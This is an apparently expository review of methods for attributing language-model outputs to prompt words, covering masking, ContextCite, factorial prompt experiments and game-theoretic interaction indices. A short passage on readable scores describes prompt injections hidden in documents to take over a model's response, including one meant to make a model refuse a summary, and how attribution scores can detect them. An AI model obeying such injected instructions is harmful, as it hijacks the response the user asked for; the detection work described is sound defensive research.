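Many applications put a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, before the user's input. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replaced each word of such prompts in turn with an underscore. They scored each response for length, readability or closeness to a topic, rather than checking whether the answer stayed the same. A word's importance is the average absolute difference between the scores with and without the word masked, over three responses per prompt. A developer can use this to ask, for example, which word makes the responses so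 long.

Absolute differences can overstate a word's importance when responses vary at random. If response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 words, two responses to the same prompt differ by about 23 words on average, so a word with no effect would get an importance of about 23. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) largely avoids this error. Its method replaces a token with synonyms, samples many responses to the original and changed prompts (40 each in its example code), and calculates the average distance between the two groups. It then subtracts the average distance within each group, so ordinary variation mostly cancels out.

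Hackmann and colleagues tested their method by adding suffixes such as "Give a detailed answer" to system prompts and comparing the effect of the whole suffix with the importance of its strongest word. The two were positively correlated for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B, though there were too few Llama results to be certain of the correlation for that model. The strongest word usually had a larger effect than the whole suffix. The researchers expected this because words in a suffix can push the score in opposite directions and partly cancel.

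The exception was "Respond in the form of a long story". With GPT-3.5 Turbo and questions from SQuAD 2, a reading comprehension dataset, the whole suffix usually changed response length more than its strongest word did. Hackmann and colleagues suggest that "long" and "story" both lengthen the response, but only when the full suffix is present. They conclude that masking several words at once deserves further research.

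The conclusion is sensible, but the result does not show that the words interact. Suppose that "long" and "story" together add 100 words to a response:

- If each adds 50 regardless of the other, masking either one costs 50 words, and the interaction is 0.
- If each would add 80 on its own, masking either one costs only 20, and the interaction is −60.
- If each would add 20 on its own, masking either one costs 80, and the interaction is +60.

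The suffix has a larger effect than its strongest word in all three cases, but this shows only that each word has some effect without the other. If the model needed both words, masking either one would have the full effect of 100, and the strongest word would score the same as the suffix. Plain addition therefore fits the result better than the explanation that the model needs the full suffix. Masking "long" and "story" separately and together, and keeping the sign of each change, would show which explanation is right.

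### Averaging over every possible token

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does keep the sign. Its score for a token is

A = ln [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown) ].

The denominator averages the probability of the response over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token in that position given the rest of the prompt. The score is positive if the actual token made the response more likely than this average, and negative if it made the response less likely.

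A score near zero could mean that the token is irrelevant or that the other words already imply it. To partly distinguish these cases, the paper also calculates the entropy of the possible replacements, which is low when the rest of the prompt leaves few plausible choices. When the score is near zero, a token with low entropy is easy to guess from the context, while one with high entropy is unpredictable but makes no difference, so the paper calls it noise. Entropy would help with a prompt like the one about the doctor and his patient, where each noun suggests the other, but it does not identify which words make the token predictable or show what would happen if they were removed too.

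The experiments cover seven prompts and eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters. The paper reports that even models this small require a lot of computation, because each score involves trying the whole vocabulary in one position. Scoring a pair of tokens the same way would mean trying every combination, or 2.5 billion replacements per pair with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The paper suggests trying only the most probable tokens, which would reduce the computation for single scores and make pair scores at least conceivable.

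### Newer models and combined changes

The models in the ZIP study date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The closest work to an update is *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* by Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), although they did not replicate the ZIP score. They studied two Qwen-3.5 and two Gemma-3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they deleted each word of a prompt in turn and measured the absolute change in the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. In another, they deleted words from the model's own written reasoning and checked whether its most likely next word changed.

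Words with little apparent meaning often made a difference. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" as the next word from 14.4 to 8.5 percent, which made "significant", at 12.1 percent, the most likely next word. Jiang and colleagues then asked each model whether deleting such influential words would change its output. The models wrongly answered no for 9 to 68 percent of the influential prompt words, depending on the model and dataset. The wording of the question may explain some of these errors, because it included the claim that common function words are almost always filler. But human annotators who judged a sample of 150 words from the written reasoning that one of the models had dismissed also found 87 percent of them superfluous.

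These results make general sensitivity to edits a more plausible explanation for similar ZIP scores, but they do not rule out joint effects. A word like "and" means little by itself and serves to connect other words, so its influence could be an interaction with them.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to improve answers by suppressing the most influential prompt word that the model classed as irrelevant, setting its stored attention data to zero. For the smallest model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.3 to 81.2 percent. Suppressing the top three such words gave 81.1 percent and the top five gave 81.2 percent, no better than suppressing one. Yet suppressing a single, randomly chosen lower-ranked word raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across their tests. Separate gains that do not add up hint at redundancy, but they do not establish it, because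 average accuracy can hide improvements and errors that cancel out.

Changing several parts of a prompt together gives more direct evidence. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this with whole instructions and examples instead of words. They had Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B complete "3+2=" after every combination of ten solved sums, five of which were wrong. Each combination appeared with no instruction and with each of seven instructions, making 8,192 prompts. For each prompt, they measured the probability of "5" relative to its probability when the prompt was only the question.

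One of the seven instructions was a single underscore, the symbol that Hackmann and colleagues used as a mask. It had no significant effect on Mistral but significantly lowered GPT-OSS's score. The effect was small, but it means that even an apparently neutral mask can change the output.

A model that added up the examples' separate effects explained 72 percent of the variation in Mistral's scores and 76 percent in GPT-OSS's. Including interactions among the examples raised this to as much as 86 and 80 percent, which for Mistral was about half of what the additive model had missed. In the clearest pattern, each example with a wrong sum lowered the score, but most of the selected interactions between two wrong examples were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS). A second wrong example usually did less damage than its separate effect would predict. If Lauziere and colleagues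 had only removed one example at a time from the full prompt, each wrong example would have looked less harmful than it was on its own.

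## Reasons to begin with independent word effects

Lauziere and colleagues could find that a second wrong example did less damage than expected only because they had an expectation, namely the sum of the examples' separate effects. Any measurement of interaction needs one. For a set S of visible words, the additive baseline predicts

b(S) = b₀ + Σ bᵢ,

where each visible word adds a fixed amount bᵢ whatever the other words are. The interactions are whatever v(S) contains beyond that sum.

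This reason for starting with independent effects is hard to dispute, but it only requires an analyst to write down a sum of word effects, without having to believe the sum is accurate. Researchers who stop at the sum usually also claim that there are too many combinations to test, that combinations seldom matter, that sums predict well enough, or that nobody could read a longer explanation.

### Additive on which scale?

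In the earlier example, two words that each add 2 to the log-odds do not interact on that scale, but their interaction in probabilities is −0.28. On the probability scale, the baseline predicts 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.50 = 1.26, which is impossible. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which traces a generated statement to sentences in the documents the model was given, therefore fits its sums to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does the same when scoring tokens.

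A change of scale can remove some interactions but not others. In the invented example of the doctor and his patient, the output was 0 with neither noun, 0.8 with either one alone and 1.0 with both. If we stretch the top of the scale until the step from 0.8 to 1.0 is as large as the step from 0 to 0.8, the nouns become additive. Stretching can't do this for "not good", because "good" raises the output when "not" is masked and lowers it when "not" is visible, and any scale that keeps the outputs in the same order preserves both directions. It can't remove the interactions in the AND and OR filters either, because a word that changes nothing in one context still changes nothing there on any other scale. An effect that reverses or vanishes is therefore stronger evidence of interaction than one that only shrinks.

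### Counting the combinations

A text of 100 words has 100 single words to mask, 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even the 100 runs needed to mask each word separately can be too many for a large model. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out partly by running a smaller model in place of the target, but the scores match the target's less closely as the substitute gets smaller.

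These counts apply only when every combination is measured separately, which isn't necessary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical result showing that if a response depends on only k of d sentences, and a random mask hides each sentence with probability one half, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d. In one example they used 32 masked versions of a 98-sentence context, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

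The same reasoning suggests that including pairs may be practical. Adding all 4,950 pairs to the 100 words gives 5,050 candidate effects, but the natural logarithm of the number of candidates rises only from 4.6 to 8.5. If the result carries over to pairs and only a few of them matter, finding them might take a few times as many runs rather than fifty times as many. The number of runs required therefore rules out an exhaustive search, but ignoring pairs also requires some reason to think that the important effects are few and simple.

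### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

Statisticians who design experiments use three rules of thumb about which effects are likely to matter. Effect sparsity means that only a few possible effects matter. Hierarchy means that single factors tend to matter more than pairs, and pairs more than triples. Heredity means that an interaction is more likely to matter if its factors also have effects of their own. *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* extends these rules from planned experiments to predictive models, where most possible interactions are also unlikely to help.

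JMP (2026), a maker of statistics software, defines strong and weak forms of heredity for a three-way interaction ABC. Under strong heredity, a model that includes ABC must also include A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. Under weak heredity, it needs only one chain, such as B and BC.

The rules are patterns seen in past experiments, not theorems. They may fit words less well than machine settings, because much of grammar exists to let words modify one another. "Not" and "very", for example, serve almost entirely to modify other words. Finding out whether language models follow the rules requires measurements on the models themselves.

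The same tradition has a long-standing argument against changing one factor at a time. Suppose we have eight runs to score seven words, and each run's output has random variation with variance σ². Leave-one-out uses one run for the full prompt and one for each word. Each score is the difference between two runs, so its variance is 2σ². We could instead choose the maskings so that every word is visible in four runs and masked in four, with each other word visible in half of the runs in each group. Each score is then the difference between two averages of four runs, so its variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2, and its standard error is half that of leave-one-out.

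A design this small can't separate a word's effect from certain interactions between other words, so its precise estimates rest on the assumption that those interactions are negligible. With only three words, eight runs cover every combination, and the assumption is unnecessary. Studies that change one word at a time, such as *Think or Step-by-Step?*, are less precise and can't detect interactions.

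### How well sums predict

ContextCite is the best-known evidence that a sum of separate effects can describe a current kind of language model. The method hides, on average, half of the sentences at random and computes the log-odds of the model's original statement. It repeats this for a few dozen masks, then uses the Lasso to fit a sum of sentence effects to the results. This is essentially LIME with equal weight on every mask.

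In the 98-sentence example about Antarctic weather, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The outputs fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were visible, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. With only 32 masks, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out at finding influential sentences and at predicting the effects of random masks. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. Equal weights also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP's weights, especially with few masks.

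This is good evidence that the scores are useful but weaker evidence of additivity. The main measure of prediction is a rank correlation, which measures only whether the sum puts the masked versions in the right order. In the example of the doctor and the patient, a sum that gives each noun 0.5 predicts 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, while the true values are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The ranking is perfect even though the interaction is −0.6. Plots of predicted against actual log-odds for randomly chosen examples are more direct evidence, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge the fit in those plots broadly faithful.

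The evidence for sparsity has a similar gap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. By that standard, two sentences that state the same fact might both count as irrelevant.

They expect a sum to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and recommend checking the fit on a few extra masks. But the extra masks can miss the problem too. If any one of five sentences is enough for the answer, a random mask hides all five once in 32 tries on average, so there is a 36 percent chance that none of 32 masks hides all five. With ten such sentences, the chance that no mask hides them all is 97 percent. When no mask hides them all, the output barely changes, every score is near zero, and the sum fits almost perfectly on both the original and the extra masks.

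The most relevant test for word attribution is a brief one by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who scored individual words on DROP, a reading comprehension dataset. Their method still matched or beat the alternatives, but its predictions correlated less well with the actual outputs than they did for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. Only the second explanation would be a reason to model interactions, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. Even when an additive model fits fairly well, it can miss a good deal. The one Lauziere and colleagues used left about a quarter of the variation unexplained when the units were worked sums.

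### Low sensitivity is not additivity

A more theoretical argument concerns which functions transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, learn easily. For a function of n bits, the sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually. The average sensitivity over all inputs is 1 for a function that copies the first bit, roughly √n for a majority vote, and n for parity, which indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd.

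Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny changes to its parameters substantially change its output on long inputs. Training is therefore unlikely to find such a transformer. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the data from random ten-bit functions and had them predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones.

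The link to interactions is a formula. If each input xᵢ is +1 or −1, any function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, with a weight λ_P for each set P. Its average sensitivity is

Σ λ_P² × |P|,

so low sensitivity leaves little room for products of many inputs. If we let +1 stand for a visible word and −1 for a masked one, this is a reason to expect few interactions among dozens of words at once.

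Hahn and Rofin describe a bias in transformers towards functions of low sensitivity, but this is no reason to expect few interactions between pairs of words. The parity of two bits has an average sensitivity of 2 however long the input is, and they note that transformers learn such small parities well. Redundancy can lower sensitivity further. An OR filter with ten trigger words can be changed by hiding or revealing one word only when at most one trigger is visible. Its average sensitivity is therefore 0.02, far below that of a filter that looks at a single word. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) states more generally that functions of low sensitivity contain redundant information across the input. The bias may therefore favour redundancy, which is the kind of interaction that leave-one-out misses.

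A newer theorem doesn't support starting with independent word effects either. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study sensitivity at each input, not just the average. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has low sensitivity at many inputs. This excludes functions with no inputs of zero sensitivity, including the two-bit parity that Hahn and Rofin count as learnable. However, it also excludes copying the first bit, which involves no interaction. The theorem doesn't exclude the majority vote, in which every bit's effect depends on the others, and the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained learned it reliably.

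Both results apply in the limit of very long inputs, and transformers do learn to copy the first bit at ordinary lengths. Hahn and Rofin also show that parity becomes easy when a transformer writes down intermediate steps, because each step depends on only a few symbols. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can therefore combine its input in ways it would struggle to learn in a single step.

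### Readable scores and careless screening

Scores for a hundred words can be shown as highlighting on the text itself, while the 4,950 pair interactions need a large table that few people would read. Individual scores are also enough for some tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used them to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's response. One type of attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 test cases, and the injected text received the highest score in 90 of them. Individual scores could reveal these attacks because each came from a single passage.

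A more instructive failure involved Phi-3-mini and another type of attack, which was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a lake in New York. The highest score went to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the attack. Perhaps the attack had no effect, or perhaps either passage was enough to cause a refusal. Removing each passage separately and then both would help to show which explanation is right.

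An analyst can test many pairs and still keep the explanation readable by showing only the few largest interactions beside the single-word scores. One shortcut is to score all 100 words by leave-one-out, keep the top ten and test only the 45 pairs among them. This uses heredity as a search rule and takes 145 masked runs, compared with 5,050 for testing every word and every pair.

The shortcut loses different information depending on how the single-word scores were calculated. The table gives each word's score in three invented cases where the output is 0 or 1. The last column gives the Banzhaf value, a word's average effect over all sets of the other words.

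| Case | Word alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Average over random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five words, any one is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Five words, all are needed | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Two words that cancel out | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out scoring discards all five words in the first case, and scoring each word alone discards all five in the second. Averaging keeps them, but their scores are small enough to fall below a cutoff.

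The third case is an exclusive-or, in which the output is 1 if exactly one of the words is visible. Double negation is close to this. Take "It is not true that he did not pay", and let the output be 1 if the model concludes that he didn't pay. The sentence means he didn't pay only when it contains exactly one "not". Adding either "not" therefore changes the output by +1 if the other is absent and by −1 if it is present, so the average effect of each is zero, while their interaction is −2.

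Whether this pair obeys heredity depends on the zero point. If x and y are 1 for a visible "not" and 0 for a masked one, the output is x + y − 2xy, which has single effects as well as an interaction. If visible and masked are coded as +1 and −1 instead, the output is ½ − ½xy, which has no single effects. JMP gives a related reason for requiring heredity in a model, which is that when the lower-order terms are included, moving the zero point or changing the units of a continuous factor doesn't change the fitted model. That is a good reason to keep single effects in a model that has interactions, but not to assume that words without single effects don't interact.

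Testing each word alone and then leaving each word out takes 200 masked runs for 100 words and catches all three cases in the table. If only two words affect the output, this screen can't miss their interaction, because four zero scores would mean that the output never changes. With three words, it can miss one that matters. Suppose a spam filter requires "claim" and at least one of "free" and "prize". "Free" has no effect alone because "claim" is missing, and leaving it out has no effect because "prize" is still there. Averaging over random masks does catch "free", with an average effect of ¼, but misses the double negation. Leave-one-out is therefore unreliable when repeated information is likely, and averages are unreliable when reversals are likely.

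### Varying several parts of a prompt at once

When a prompt has only a few parts of interest, screening is unnecessary. A factorial experiment tests combinations of the parts and estimates their individual effects and interactions from the same runs.

Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, used a factorial design to study how prompts shape GPT-5's interpretations of a footnote in a 1975 paper. The footnote credits the historian of science Derek Price with a distinction between "references" and "citations". The prompts either asked for interpretations directly or led the model through four steps, and they included either no example interpretations, examples that suited the footnote or examples that suited it poorly. Simons ran each of the six resulting prompts 15 times and collected five interpretations per run, or 75 per prompt. Simons then coded the interpretations for 21 themes and fitted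 a model with interaction terms for each theme.

Two of the themes make a good comparison. The table excludes the poorly suited examples and shows how many of the 75 interpretations contained each theme.

| Theme | Direct, no examples | Direct, examples | Four steps, no examples | Four steps, examples | Additive prediction for the last prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The footnote presents the distinction as settled | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 + 5 − 2 = 10 |
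| The footnote sides with Price's research programme | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 + 3 − 5 = 3 |

The effects on the first theme are exactly additive. For the second, the interaction is 5 interpretations out of 75, or 6.7 percentage points. The examples made this theme less common in the direct prompt and more common in the four-step prompt, so their average effect is only 0.7 points. Simons suggests that the steps and the examples jointly encourage the theme. That may be right, but the counts are small and the interaction's standard error is roughly 6 points, so chance could easily explain it.

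As the number of parts grows, trying every combination soon becomes impractical, but random combinations can be tested instead. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 whether texts expressed gratitude, positive meaning making or negative core beliefs, which are sweeping negative judgments about oneself, other people or the world. For each concept, they assembled 50 prompts at random from alternative descriptions, definitions and rules. They compared GPT-5.4's average performance with and without each component. One rule, that negative remarks about particular people don't count as core beliefs, lowered recall (the share of true cases found) by 0.13 and raised precision (the share of detections that were correct) by 0.11. Only three of 71 components improved both measures, each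 by 0.01.

These averages use all 50 prompts, which a one-at-a-time study couldn't do, but they don't include interactions. Fifty prompts are also too few to estimate every pair separately, since the 15 optional rules for negative core beliefs alone form 105 pairs. An analyst would need more prompts or would have to assume, as the sparsity rule does, that most pairs don't matter.

Another part of the study does include a small factorial comparison, in which Anglin and colleagues added labelled examples to the worst and the best of the 50 prompts. For negative core beliefs with GPT-5.4, the examples raised the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.55 to 0.81 for the worst prompt and from 0.83 to 0.86 for the best. The interaction is 0.86 − 0.83 − 0.81 + 0.55 = −0.23, so good instructions and examples partly replace each other. The ceiling explains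 some of this, because adding the two separate gains to the worst prompt's score predicts 1.09, and F1 cannot exceed 1. But adding the gains in log-odds, treating the scores as if they were probabilities, still predicts 0.94, well above the actual 0.86.

Adding an explanation to each labelled example lowered the weaker prompt's score from 0.81 to 0.56 but raised the stronger prompt's from 0.86 to 0.91. Anglin and colleagues selected the examples and explanations separately for each prompt, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable, and the rise of 0.05 is small enough to be chance. Still, a developer who looked only at the average effect of explanations, −0.10, would have dropped them and missed the highest-scoring prompt.

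## Interaction indices from game theory

An analyst can report every effect and interaction when only a few parts of a prompt vary, as in Anglin and colleagues' comparison of prompts with and without examples. For the words of a text, the equivalent is the full list of Möbius coefficients, which has 2ⁿ entries for n words. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) say that the number of coefficients makes them difficult to interpret.

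An interaction index shortens the list by giving one score to each set of up to k words, where k is an order the analyst chooses. At order two, a ten-word sentence gets 10 word scores and 45 pair scores. Joint effects of three or more words have no scores of their own, so the index has to include them in the word and pair scores.

The toy model of "break a leg", which outputs 1 only if the input contains all three words, is a good test because the three-way interaction is the only effect to fold into the scores for single words and pairs. If an order-two explanation left that interaction out, every score would be 0 and the idiom's effect would not appear in the explanation.

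### Four properties are no longer enough

The Shapley value is the only rule for scoring single words that has four particular properties. Each property has a natural version for sets of words:

- Efficiency: the scores of all sets up to order k sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: words that play the same role get the same scores, alone and in combination with other words.
- Dummy: if a word never changes the output, it scores zero, and so does every set that contains it.
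- Linearity: if the value function is the sum of two others, so are the scores.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) emphasise in *Faith-Shap* that these properties do not determine a unique rule once pairs also have scores. In the idiom, symmetry gives all three words the same score w and all three pairs the same score p, and efficiency then requires only that 3w + 3p = 1. A rule could give each pair ⅓ and each word 0, or each pair ½ and each word −1/6. It could also give each pair 0 and each word ⅓, which is the word's Shapley value. To get a unique rule, a researcher has to add a requirement or replace one.

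The indices that people use all start from the second difference of two words i and j, measured while some set T of other words is visible:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

For a larger set S, Δ_S(T) is the alternating sum Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T ∪ L) over all subsets L of S. When T is empty, this sum is the Möbius coefficient m(S). In the idiom, the second difference of any pair of words is 0 when the third word is masked and 1 when it is visible, so its average over contexts depends on the weight given to contexts where the third word is visible.

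### Five answers for one idiom

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999, is

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain no word of S. To picture the weights, tie the pair together, reveal the tied pair and all other words in random order, and take the second difference when the pair arrives. The third word of the idiom comes first half the time, so each pair scores ½.

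This index measures how much the presence of one word changes another word's Shapley value. If "leg" is always visible, the output requires only "break" and "a", and each has a Shapley value of ½. If "leg" is always masked, both have a Shapley value of 0. Grabisch and Roubens turned this relationship into a requirement, the recursive axiom, which fixes the pair scores once the word scores are known. For a single word the formula gives the Shapley value, here ⅓, so the three word scores already add up to the whole output of 1. Adding the three pair scores of ½ brings the total to 2.5. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes dropping efficiency as the main step behind the index. The pair scores are therefore best read as extra information about the Shapley values, not as further shares of the output.

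The Banzhaf interaction index weights all contexts equally:

B(S) = Σ Δ_S(T) / 2^(n − |S|).

The Banzhaf interaction index measures the average interaction between words when a coin flip decides whether each other word is visible. Each pair in the three-word idiom scores ½ and each word ¼, for a total of 2.25. The index lacks efficiency but has a property called 2-efficiency. If we merge two words into one unit, the unit's score with any other word is the sum of the two words' separate scores with it. In a four-word idiom, each pair scores ¼, and if we merge two of the words, the merged unit scores ¼ + ¼ = ½ with each remaining word. The Shapley interaction index gives ⅓ before the merger and ½ after it, so the merged score is not the sum of the separate ones. 2-efficiency is useful when a tokenizer has cut words into pieces, because an analyst can add token scores to get word scores.

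Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, kept efficiency and gave up the recursive axiom. Their index gives every set smaller than k its Möbius coefficient m(S) and every set of exactly k words

(k / n) × Σ Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|).

Here the two words of a pair stay separate in the random order, and T contains only the words that come before both of them. The third word comes before the other two in a third of all orders, so each pair scores ⅓. Each word scores 0, because no word has an effect alone. The index thus separates a word's individual effect from its effect in combination with others. The added requirement, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call the interaction distribution axiom, assigns a joint effect of more than k words only to sets of exactly k words. The index is named after the Taylor series, in which a final remainder term accounts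 for everything the earlier terms leave out.

Tsai and colleagues objected to both added axioms as less natural than the original four, and looked for the best surrogate instead. Faith-Shap chooses the scores e(S) that minimise

Σ π(T) × [ v(T) − Σ e(S) ]²,

where the inner sum covers all subsets S of T with at most k words, including the empty set, and π(T) are the same weights as in Kernel SHAP. The infinite weights at both ends again guarantee efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other best-fitting index of this kind has all four properties. At order two, the pair scores also have a direct formula:

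e(i, j) = 6 × Σ [ (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(T).

In the idiom this gives ½ per pair, and efficiency then leaves −1/6 per word.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, instead repaired the oldest index. The "n" in their n-Shapley values is the chosen order, called k here. At order two, the pairs keep their Shapley interaction scores, and each word's score is its Shapley value minus half the scores of all pairs that contain it:

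Φᵢ = φᵢ − ½ Σ I(i, j).

At order two, each word of the idiom gets ⅓ − ½ × (½ + ½) = −1/6. Going from order k − 1 to order k adds a correction to the score of each smaller set S. The correction is the sum of the Shapley interaction scores of all k-word sets that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number with index k − |S| (−½, 1/6 and 0 for indices 1, 2 and 3). At order three, the pairs of the idiom therefore fall to ½ − ½ = 0, the words rise to −1/6 + 1/6 = 0, and the triple gets 1.

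All five indices have symmetry, the dummy property and linearity. The table shows where they differ.

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all scores | What makes the index unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2.5 | Recursive axiom, with Shapley values for words |
| Banzhaf interaction | ¼ | ½ | 2.25 | Recursive axiom, with Banzhaf values for words |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 | Efficiency and the interaction distribution axiom |
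| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | ½ | 1 | Efficiency and best fit to v(S) |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | ½ | 1 | Efficiency, with Shapley interaction scores at the top order |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here only because the idiom is short. If it had four words, all of them necessary, Faith-Shap would give 0.3 per pair and −0.2 per word, while n-Shapley values would be ⅓ per pair and −¼ per word.

Tsai and colleagues also collect formulas that make the pair scores easier to compare. Each score is the average second difference when every other word is revealed with probability x, and the indices differ in how they choose x between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf index always uses x = ½. The Shapley interaction index, and therefore n-Shapley values, draw x uniformly from the whole range. Faith-Shap gives more weight to values near the middle (density 6x(1 − x)), and Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small values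 (density 2(1 − x)). The average x is ⅓ for Shapley-Taylor and ½ for the others, which explains the pair scores in the table.

### Why a word can score below zero

At order two, a word's score is one coefficient in a sum and makes sense only together with the others. This is why "leg" can score −1/6 even though adding it never lowers the output. The table shows each efficient index's prediction, which is the sum of the scores of all visible words and pairs.

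| Visible words | True output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap and n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| any two | 0 | ⅓ | 1/6 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No sum of word and pair scores can be 0 for every set of one or two words and 1 for all three. Faith-Shap's pair scores of ½ make the sum rise steeply when the third word is added, and its negative word scores keep the sum low before that. Shapley-Taylor is right for single words but off by ⅓ for each of the three pairs, while Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 for each single word and each pair. These six sets have equal weight, so Faith-Shap's total squared error is half of Shapley-Taylor's.

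A reader can also recover a word's Shapley value by adding half of its pair scores to its own score, as Baniecki and colleagues prove. For Faith-Shap this gives −1/6 + ½ = ⅓, and for Shapley-Taylor 0 + ⅓ = ⅓. The efficient indices give each word the same total and differ only in how much of it they assign to the word alone. Splitting each pair score equally between its two words is a choice, and directional variants split it differently.

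Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the Shapley interaction index amplifies interactions because it lacks efficiency. In a ten-word idiom, for example, each of the 45 pairs scores 1/9, so the pair scores sum to 5 although the output never exceeds 1. Restoring efficiency does not necessarily reduce the pair scores. The n-Shapley values keep them the same and offset them with a score of −0.4 for each word. Faith-Shap's pair scores sum to about 2.5 and Shapley-Taylor's to 1. For long idioms, Shapley-Taylor is therefore the easiest to read as a division of the output, although it fits the partly masked texts less well.

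### Opposite signs for the same pair

Tsai and colleagues constructed an example where the indices differ on whether an interaction is positive. Eleven people can join a task. One person alone achieves nothing, and a larger group achieves its size minus 0.1 for each pair in it, because some pairs cooperate badly. The second difference for any two people is +1.9 if nobody else has joined, −1.1 if one other person has, and −0.1 if two or more have. Whether the score is positive therefore depends on how much weight an index gives to the case where nobody else has joined.

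| Index | Weight on the pair alone | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 18% | 0.10 |
| Shapley interaction | 10% | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 5% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | −0.11 |

If the penalty is 0.2 per pair instead of 0.1, the full group of eleven achieves 0. All Shapley-Taylor scores are then 0, although a group of five still achieves 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19.

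Tsai and colleagues think a pair's score should be close to the actual penalty. That is reasonable for larger groups, but two people on their own do achieve something that neither could achieve alone. None of these averages concentrates on the complete group either, which corresponds to a prompt as the user wrote it. The Banzhaf index gives only 0.2 percent of its weight to the context in which all nine others are present, and even the Shapley interaction index gives it only 10 percent. A developer who wants to know what two words do in the finished prompt should use the single second difference with everything else visible, which here is −0.1.

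### Additive models and functional ANOVA

The efficient indices can disagree only about joint effects of more than k words. Bordt and von Luxburg make this precise with generalized additive models. These are functions of the form

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S),

where each term depends only on the features in one set S. In the simplest such models every set contains a single feature, and a model of order k allows sets of up to k features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if the model has this form, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at order k all give the same scores, and these are the model's own terms.

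"Not good" has only two words, so order two is enough. All three indices give 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3 for the pair. The Shapley interaction index also gives −3 for the pair, but it gives each word its Shapley value, which is 0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not".

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, gives a small example of how much the pairs can add. The output is 1 if only word 1 is visible, or if words 2 and 3 are visible without word 1, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are zero, even though each word can change the output. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for word 1, −1 for each pair containing word 1, +1 for the pair of words 2 and 3, and 0 for everything else. Since the triple's coefficient is zero, any of the three efficient indices describes this function completely at order two.

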